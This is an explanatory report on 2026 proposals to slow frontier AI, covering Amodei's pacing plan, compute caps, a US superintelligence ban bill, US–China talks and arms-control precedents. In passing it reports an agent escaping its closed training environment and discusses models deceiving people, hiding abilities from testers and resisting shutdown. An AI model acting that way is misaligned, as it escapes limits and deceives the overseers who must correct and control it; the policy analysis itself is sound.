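Amodei published his essay on Saturday, 12 September (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). Anthropic had earlier urged AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors, Scientific American reports. By September, Amodei thought they had begun to do so. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the industry had to slow down.

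Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models display the problems that researchers need to solve. He argues that gaining even a year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. This is a good answer to people who ask what a pause is for, but it does not explain why a pause should wait until the problems have appeared.

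His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, partly because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally risky.
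- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The plan's summary contains no compute figure. Amodei says pacing means only that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that training or technical progress halts.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release. A "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be harder still. Amodei compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. The comparison fits a compute cap better than it fits his own proposal, because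 inspectors can count chips as they could count missiles, but nobody has agreed on how to measure the speed of self-improvement.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined what American legislation should contain: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. The one limit on compute he would keep is American export controls on chips, which restrict China's supply but not Anthropic's.

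The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this far too little and objects that Amodei mostly asserts that careful work can make the risks very small. By racing to stay ahead, Anthropic pushes its rivals to race too, though it hopes to raise standards by being both the leading company and the most responsible one. Mowshowitz thinks even its best practices are woefully inadequate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

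### Which industry leaders agreed

Several of Amodei's competitors welcomed the essay but disagreed about who should set the rules (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

| Leader | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Progress should be slower than it could be, but should continue |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Amodei's direction is right; an industry-funded standards body should test models |
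| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right"; rival companies should check each other's models |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Deliberate pacing is welcome, but a handful of companies must not control it |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company should set its own pace |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | The market is enough, and no new laws are needed |

A few days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support international ways of deciding when development should "slow or stop". OpenAI went furthest in this respect, since the others who favoured pacing spoke mostly about tests and standards. Zuckerberg and Huang relied on incentives companies already have, such as legal liability. Zuckerberg took this position although his own chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July statement. Huang's company sells the chips that a compute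 cap would leave partly idle.

### Slowing down compared with stopping at a ceiling

Whether a slower pace or a compute cap delays a dangerous model longer depends on how quickly training methods improve. Suppose that danger begins at 1,000 times (an invented figure) the effective compute of today's largest training run, where effective compute means FLOP multiplied by the gain from better methods. If the compute in the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI finds it has since 2020, and methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches the danger level in about 2.6 years (ln 1,000 ÷ ln 15).

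| Policy | Time to danger if methods improve 3× a year | Time to danger if methods improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
| All progress at half the pace | 5.1 years | 3.5 years |
| Compute capped at today's largest run | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |
| The same cap, lowered as methods improve | Not reached | Not reached |

The fixed cap gives the longer delay if methods improve slowly, but halving the pace gives the longer delay if they improve fast, because it slows research as well as the growth of training runs. Halving the pace would gain about two years in either case, roughly what Amodei hopes for. If he is right that AI is speeding up AI research, the right-hand column is the better guide, and a fixed cap looks weaker than it did in 2023.

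However, the calculation favors the slower pace because it assumes that somebody can measure overall progress and hold every company to half of it. It also assumes that a cap doesn't slow research, although some evidence suggests that good methods depend on large experiments. Only a cap that keeps falling prevents progress from reaching the danger level.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

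On 23 September, Bernie Sanders, a senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, presented a bill that would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, give two definitions, and a system that meets either would be illegal:

- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so.
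- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The second definition resembles the one in MIRI's draft agreement. The first is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system would only have to match people across a broad range of tasks. Zhao wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that AI was very close to exceeding the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI engineer, described superhuman software engineering and breakthroughs in mathematics. If they are right, a prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already meet the first definition.

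The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Including deception makes the list very broad, because even a fairly weak model can deceive someone. In November, Reason magazine warned in a headline that the ban would criminalise today's AI. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

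The ban comes with a pause on the development of advanced AI, which would last until a new federal department was running and had set rules for safe development. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work on a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke or evaded the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

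The summary gives no compute threshold and does not define which development counts as advanced. This matters most for the pause, because a company needs to know whether a training run is legal before starting it. The requirement to submit plans could help once the department existed, since officials could reject a large run before it began. They would still have to predict the model's capabilities, and compute is one of the few things they could determine confidently from a plan.

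The pause would apply in the United States whether or not other countries agreed to one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a unilateral mandatory pause. The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls, and Sanders urged President Trump to raise the subject with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' concern, credited them for confronting superintelligence but asked for "a more measured approach". By November, Casar had named a narrower ban, on AI that improves itself, as a priority for the next Congress.

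### A lawsuit and a proposed compact

On 12 November, several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity. An order would normally bind only the companies sued, so other developers could continue. A judge who granted one would also have to decide which models count as the most advanced, and might well look for a measurable threshold.

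On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. A compute limit could fit under human oversight, but Burnham did not propose one. Governments might sign such a compact fairly easily, because nothing it covers would require them to give up a model.

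### OpenAI's limits relative to people

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It states that developers must continue to build smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman therefore assume that someone may build superintelligence, while Sanders, Casar and Miotti want to prevent it. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build it than lose human control over the future.

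Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a proposal by Altman and Brockman for limits that could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Developers would have to demonstrate that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Altman and Brockman do not specify where that threshold lies, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. For that reason, Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

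Downes is too harsh about the idea but fair about its present state. A limit tied to monitoring has a clear purpose, since people can't correct a system they can't follow. The part about human abilities is more worrying, because if it includes what people can do with AI's help, each new model would raise the limit for the next one.

OpenAI did offer some evidence that it would hold back. It said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. A company that has lost ground this way has a good reason to want rules that also restrain its rivals.

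Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a version of the prediction error that Pachocki had proposed the week before. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight every time has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. For instance, the limit could forbid anyone from training a model with a perplexity below 6 on an agreed set of texts.

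A perplexity limit would avoid one of the main weaknesses of a compute cap, because a developer with a more efficient method would still have to stop at the same perplexity. Perplexity also falls fairly smoothly during pre-training, so a developer could halt a run when it reached the limit. But the limit would miss much of what models gain from post-training and inference, because a model can become far better at mathematics or programming without predicting ordinary text any better. Developers could also cheat by leaving out training data that resembled the test. Inspectors would need secret test texts and access to the unfinished model, and would have to adjust for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

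### Limiting abilities or limiting compute

A limit on dangerous abilities directly targets what people fear. It does not weaken when training becomes cheaper, and it does not restrict large but harmless models. But as MIRI argues, nobody can test a model before it exists. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier scheme from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and pause if a model fails. Alaga and Schuett also warn that new capabilities can emerge unpredictably as developers scale models up.

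| What the rule limits | Earliest reliable check | Effect of better training methods | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | The limit weakens | It only roughly predicts ability |
| Perplexity | During the run | The limit holds in pre-training | It misses gains from post-training and inference |
| Dangerous abilities | After the run | The limit holds | The dangerous model already exists |

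The timing problem is less serious when danger grows slowly from one model to the next. If a model can give a little help with a biological weapon, testers may notice before its successor can give a lot, and a pause at that point is useful. The problem is most serious when one training run produces a large jump, or when a model can hide its abilities from testers. Supporters of very low compute caps, above all MIRI, worry about these cases, while Amodei and OpenAI expect enough warning signs to slow down in time. They disagree partly about how suddenly dangerous abilities appear.

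A government could combine the two kinds of limit, using tests to decide how far developers may go and a compute cap to enforce that decision. Suppose testers are satisfied with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP, and the government allows the next one at most ten times as much effective compute. If methods have improved threefold in the meantime, the next run may use about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP. This would give each of OpenAI's successive thresholds a compute limit that an inspector could check before the run. The result would be a licensing system with a moving cap, and it would still depend on estimates of algorithmic progress, which currently differ widely.

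ControlAI responded to the September debate by pressing for a ban. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published eleven days after Amodei's essay, called on governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Voters can understand a ban on superintelligence without knowing what a FLOP is, and it does not become outdated as training gets cheaper. A developer planning a training run would still need to know whether the ban covers it. The campaigners have proposed compute thresholds for this since 2023, and the department that Sanders and Casar want to create could write one into its rules.

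## The objection that no state would agree to a cap or keep to it

The most common objection to all these proposals is that they are unrealistic. This objection includes three separate claims: governments will not sign, governments that sign will cheat, and countries outside the agreement will overtake those inside it.

Critics have made all three claims since 2023. When Reuters asked Bill Gates about the pause letter that April, he wondered whether "every country in the world" would agree to stop. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said the same month that a six-month pause would "simply benefit China". Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, added the claim about cheating in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a treaty without verification would be "toothless", because each side would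 suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

The claim that no state would agree to a cap partly conflicts with the claim that no state would keep to it. A government that expects to cheat unnoticed has little reason to refuse to sign. Governments are less likely to sign a treaty strict enough to prevent cheating, because it would let foreign inspectors into some of their most secret buildings.

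Supporters of a cap concede much of this objection. MIRI says that the political will for its proposed agreement does not exist, and that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months. PauseAI wants a treaty because it accepts that countries will not give up an advantage alone. These supporters disagree with critics mostly about whether the political will could develop in time.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

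MIRI's draft cannot work without the United States and China, whose leaders met twice in the autumn of 2026. The signs beforehand were poor. On 22 September the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked the General Assembly to create the conditions for "responsible pacing" of AI. Less than an hour later, Borenstein reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026), President Trump told the same audience that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Trump would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

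Trump also announced that AI would now be called "super intelligence". His administration's use of the term for all AI is awkward for campaigners, because it makes a ban on superintelligence sound like a ban on AI.

China's president, Xi Jinping, began a state visit to Washington the next day. The two sides' teams had already held talks on AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The visit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither government's published text contained a limit on training. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue,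 while the Chinese State Council called it the AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The next round was due in November. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that none of this involved a commitment to slow down. The Shenzhen meeting may have served as the November round, since news outlets do not seem to have reported a separate session.

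Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than President Biden's 2024 understanding with Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Trump also told the assembled leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to AI chips. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

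Xi sounded more willing. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but China's own account of the meeting describes no agreed mechanism for doing so. China risks little by favouring international rules while the United States refuses them. Neither government's published account suggests that Xi offered to limit Chinese training runs.

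This is a small start compared with the opening stages of MIRI's hypothetical route to its agreement. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a channel, but they had not announced chip tracking or advance notice of training runs, the steps that would prepare for a cap.

The claim that governments will not sign is correct about the present American government but weaker as a prediction for the next ten years. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and in about three years the people who build frontier AI went from ignoring the pause letter to asking for a slower pace. Events in the autumn did at least show that rivals can agree on something when it requires little of them. They go no further because, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global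 competition.

### What arms-control treaties can and cannot show

Proponents answer that governments have limited dangerous technologies before, even in the middle of the Cold War.

Nuclear test bans look most like a numerical cap. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The limits of detection helped determine what the treaty covered, and the same may happen with compute. France and China refused to join, and China exploded its first bomb the following year, yet the members kept to the treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force until 1990, after long arguments about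 verification.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025, so governments evidently sometimes follow a rule that does not legally bind them. But a training run can be hard to notice even from nearby, whereas seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test from other continents. The main nuclear powers also stopped testing after they had working weapons, whereas a cap would stop AI developers before they had the systems they were racing to build.

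The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a better precedent for enforcing a compute cap. Its inspectors account for uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to produce, much as inspectors under a cap would account for chips. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although the treaty is not the only reason. The treaty has also failed in each of the ways critics say a cap would. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built bombs. Iraq joined and ran a secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined, cheated and left.

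The treaty also let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. It asked weaker countries to forgo them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. A compute cap would mainly restrain the United States and China, the two countries with the most to lose from it. A hidden stock of chips would also become more useful each year as training methods improved, whereas a hidden stock of uranium would not become more potent.

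The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, which shows that industry can tolerate inspections. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The convention also lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, much as MIRI's draft does, though no member has used that right. Governments may agree to a strong inspection power and still be reluctant to use it against each other.

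The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but learned the programme's true size only when senior scientists began to defect in 1989. This is the best evidence for the claim that signatories will cheat, and it bears most directly on MIRI's proposed ban on AI research. Biological research and algorithmic research both happen in ordinary laboratories and depend on knowledge in people's heads, so inspectors would have less to count than under a cap on compute.

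The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent. Every UN member has joined. It has features that a compute cap would need:

- Members can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, so no single country can block a reduction.
- Members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside, which made staying out expensive.
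- Richer members pay poorer ones to switch.

Cheating also occurred under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Production there fell sharply after the discovery. However, the gases drift around the world, so anyone with the right instruments can measure them, and the chemical companies had substitutes to sell. A developer that gives up a frontier model has no harmless substitute. The protocol is still a good model for how to write a compute cap, but it is a poor guide to how much governments would resist one.

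Proponents cite existing treaties, but the Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed, may be closer to what MIRI wants. The United States proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, inspect every country, and punish violators without any country being able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union refused to open itself to inspection while only the Americans had the bomb, and it tested its own three years later. The country that was ahead and the country that was behind each wanted the other to move first. If talks on a compute cap break down, it will most likely be for the same reason.

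These cases refute the claim that great powers never accept limits on powerful technology. They also suggest that a treaty can survive some cheating. A few hidden chemical shells do not defeat the purpose of the chemical weapons ban, and a few secret training runs above a compute cap would be tolerable if the cap were set well below the dangerous level. But if one violation could produce an uncontrollable superintelligence, as MIRI fears, a cap would need better compliance than any of these treaties achieved.

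### Whether a Chinese regulator could be independent

Governments can also break a treaty without deciding to, if they fail to control their own officials and companies. One critic considered how ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, would work under China's system of government, and doubts that the regulators it proposes could be independent there. A regulator would face pressure from the central government, local officials, and companies with connections to both. It might start with small concessions, such as under-reporting a training run, and end by ignoring a project that was heading for superintelligence.

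Local government is the weak point in this account. Chinese local officials have often been promoted for economic growth, so they have reason to protect a successful AI company. The critic compares this with the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to shield their factories. Enforcement improved once Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Companies could also evade the cap themselves, for instance by training several models below the threshold, partly on grey-market chips, and merging them into a stronger one.

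The critic leaves open the possibility that China could keep to a treaty. China's civil nuclear industry offers a more promising arrangement, in which international inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies that answer to Party-led ministries. Those agencies are not independent, but they are competent and outsiders can check their work. A compute treaty could require the same arrangement, with foreign oversight presented as training and technical support, which local officials would find easier to accept. The Party committees inside Chinese technology companies might even help enforce the treaty if the leadership wanted them to.

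This criticism is more damaging to ControlAI's plan than to MIRI's, which would put American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres and so would not rely on either country's regulator. Political interference is not limited to China. President Trump revoked his predecessor's reporting rule for large training runs on his first day back in office. For both countries, it is safer to assume the regulator may be weak and give foreign inspectors something to count than to depend on the regulator's integrity.

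The hardest problem the critic raises is that incentives change. While China depends on foreign chips, the threat of losing access to them gives it a reason to keep an agreement. That threat matters much less once China can make its own. The United States has little reason to bargain while it holds a comfortable lead, so China may be most willing to sign when the United States is least willing.

### Carlsmith on preparing the brakes

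*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) gives a more sympathetic account of the difficulties. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He starts by noting that safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. Some opponents of restraint admit that, in a realistic scenario, humanity might survive only by slowing AI down considerably, and he says their position in that scenario amounts to "our plan is to die".

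That argument supports having the option to stop, which he calls "building the brakes", more strongly than it supports stopping now. Chip registers and inspection methods would be worth having even if governments never agreed on a number. This also weakens the objection that a cap is unrealistic. A low chance of success is a reason to have other plans, but it does not make the attempt a waste of effort unless the attempt does harm.

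Carlsmith thinks that pursuing international restraint could do harm. Such efforts tend to concentrate power over AI in fewer hands, he argues, and could unwisely give authoritarian governments an advantage. A badly executed attempt could provoke a backlash that makes people less willing to act later. He also expects better algorithms to make any compute that escapes an agreement more powerful, which could limit how long an agreement between mistrustful countries would last.

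He also distinguishes between "red-lighting", or halting progress, and "green-lighting", or approving further steps once they are safe enough. Halting is easier to arrange, because an international body would have to evaluate a new model before approving it, and that could mean sharing the model's algorithms and other secrets among the members. A strict threshold is almost entirely red-lighting, so on this point a plain cap is more realistic than licensing systems, which look more moderate. But if some progress continued despite the halt, governments would soon need a way to approve safe progress and would have to design it in a hurry.

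Carlsmith still thinks people should try. He is fairly pessimistic about both treaties and domestic regulation, though less so about domestic regulation, and he expects that political will could change dramatically once AI visibly transforms the world.

### How quickly could a country outside the cap overtake?

Schmidt's claim about China has lasted better than the other two, because companies that now favour slowing down repeat it. According to ABC News, Amodei argued for a slower pace in September 2026 but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". How soon that would happen depends on how high the cap is and how many chips those outside it can get.

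The table shows how soon the largest developer outside the United States would reach 10^27 FLOP, from two hypothetical starting points, if the United States alone capped training at that level. Fivefold growth matches the recent pace of frontier training, and the slower rates allow for a possible chip shortage. If the American cap were 10^24 FLOP, a developer elsewhere training at 10^26 would already be using a hundred times the permitted compute when the cap took effect.

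| Outsider's growth in compute | Time to reach a 10^27 cap from 10^26 | Time to reach it from 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 17 months | 5 months |
| Threefold a year | 25 months | 8 months |
| Twofold a year | 40 months | 12 months |

MIRI's estimate of about six months fits the right-hand column, where the outsider is close behind. The calculation leaves out improvements in methods, which would help both sides if they spread freely. They would help the outsider more if American developers stopped publishing their improvements or stopped looking for them.

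A country that stops alone could slow the others by withholding chips. Bessent believes that China is "probably many years behind" in making its own, according to AsiaOne, and says that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, is the best one China can buy with a licence. He also reports that Chinese customers have ordered few of them because China is trying to build its own supply. If he is right about the lag, the United States could pause for more than six months without losing its lead. Yet Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, so a government that is far enough ahead to pause may still not want to.

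Fear of being overtaken also makes little sense if the technology is as dangerous as supporters of a cap believe, because a country that won a race to build an AI nobody can control would lose along with everyone else. The fear makes sense for people who think superintelligence would obey whoever built it first. Trump appears to think along these lines, having told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins". Unless both governments abandon that belief, no treaty clause will make either willing to come second.

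### Threatening sabotage in place of signing a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an alternative that needs no formal agreement. They argue that if one state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than accept the result. Knowing this, no state would try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already describes the great powers' position.

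Rivals would begin with spying and covert interference, such as spoiling a training run so that it looked like an ordinary failure. If that did not work, they could move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres or the power stations that supply them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance and build large data centres away from cities, to keep the conflict from turning into a general war. They would combine these threats with tight security to keep chips from terrorists and with more domestic chip-making.

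The proposal deals well with states that refuse to sign, but less well with secrecy. A government that cannot verify a treaty may also be unable to find a rival's project in time to sabotage it, though it can concentrate on the few largest sites. Sabotage has to happen before the project succeeds, which makes this approach less forgiving than nuclear deterrence, where a state can retaliate after an attack.

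A small calculation shows how demanding this is. Let G be the value of success to the state that races, L its loss if rivals wreck the project, and s the chance that they find it and wreck it in time. Racing has a negative expected value only if

(1 − s) × G < s × L, or s > G ÷ (G + L)

If dominance is worth nine times what the data centres cost, the chance of timely sabotage must exceed 90% to deter a state from seeking it. Rivals could lower that threshold by threatening more than the data centres, but larger threats are more dangerous to carry out and therefore less believable.

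The trigger is also vague. A bid for dominance has no agreed definition, and one government's routine training run may look like a bid to another. If many copies of an existing model did the decisive research, there might be no unusual training run to detect. A compute cap would provide a clearer line, at least for training. The two ideas also overlap, because MIRI's draft already allows sabotage and military force after complaints and inspections have failed. Its cap could be seen as a way to tell states what will get them attacked. Without an agreement, governments would have to guess where the line was, and mistakes would be more likely. But an agreement would not resolve the doubt about whether they would be willing to act against a nuclear power.

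### Public support for slowing down

Politicians might be willing to sign an agreement if voters wanted a limit, and polls give campaigners some encouragement. The polls in the table come from the polling companies YouGov and Gallup, the research group Rethink Priorities, and two organisations that campaign on AI risk, the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute. The questions are paraphrased.

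| Poll | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | More than 20,000 US adults | Support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development? | About 60% support |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | A similar pause, in more neutral wording | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
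| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% go fast |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until proven safe, or never; 5% as fast as possible |

Polls by five organisations agree on the direction of public opinion, so the campaigners' own polls are probably not misleading about it. The size of the majority is less certain, because support for the pause was several points lower under more neutral wording in the same month, and a question that offers safety without mentioning any drawback invites agreement. These polls also predate the events of 2026. ABC News reports that public concern about catastrophic risk had been growing before the September summit.

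None of the questions mentions a limit on compute. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly might favour testing, liability, licences or Amodei's speed limit, but might oppose a ban on training above 10^25 FLOP after hearing that it would rule out the next version of a product they use. The questions also don't cover whether the United States should stop if China continues, the choice that Schmidt, Amodei and Trump all put to the public. And only Americans answered them, while a cap needs at least one other government, which does not answer to voters. An American president would learn much more about the risk of signing from a poll that named a specific cap, its drawbacks and the chance that China would stay out.

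## The objection that a cap is anticompetitive

A government might refuse a cap because of who would profit from it, even if it expected other countries to comply. Critics have raised several versions of this objection since 2023. Some think the leading companies use fear of AI to win rules that keep rivals out, which economists call regulatory capture. Others object that a cap would preserve the current ranking of companies. Antitrust lawyers worry more narrowly that competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking the law, even if their reasons are good.

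### Fear of AI as a weapon against rivals

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared the AI debate to Prohibition. Baptists supported a ban on alcohol because they thought it was harmful, and bootleggers supported it because they could profit from selling alcohol illegally. He likened the chief executives of AI companies to the bootleggers, arguing that they would make more money if regulation protected a few approved suppliers from start-ups and open-source software.

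That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of trying to capture regulation. The computer scientist Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies spread fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. The critics had interests of their own, since Andreessen's firm and Ng's both invest in AI start-ups and Meta was publishing its models' parameters for anyone to use.

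Andreessen and Ng mainly attacked licensing, and LeCun attacked restrictions on open research. Altman had proposed licences for powerful models to the US Senate in May 2023. OpenAI then suggested an international inspection agency and perhaps a limit on the annual growth of frontier capability, but no fixed ceiling. None of the three men LeCun named had signed the pause letter. The groups that did propose caps, such as ControlAI, PauseAI and MIRI, don't sell AI models. The Future of Life Institute doesn't either, though one of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

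Ng came closest to making this objection to a cap. In the week of the pause letter, he wrote that only governments could make every team stop, and that doing so would be anticompetitive. A pause can help a company that is behind. Elon Musk signed the letter a few months before he announced xAI, so he is easier to suspect of self-interest than OpenAI, which would have had to stop while it was ahead.

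In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor then vetoed. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic gave it guarded support after amendments. The opposition is some evidence against the capture theory, under which the biggest companies would welcome a compute threshold as a way to keep rivals out.

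The charge has more force against Anthropic's requests in 2026. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for mandatory testing of advanced models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* made that accusation, comparing regulatory capture to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that makers of generics could never get through it. The article objects to safety tests before release and restrictions on open models, not to a cap.

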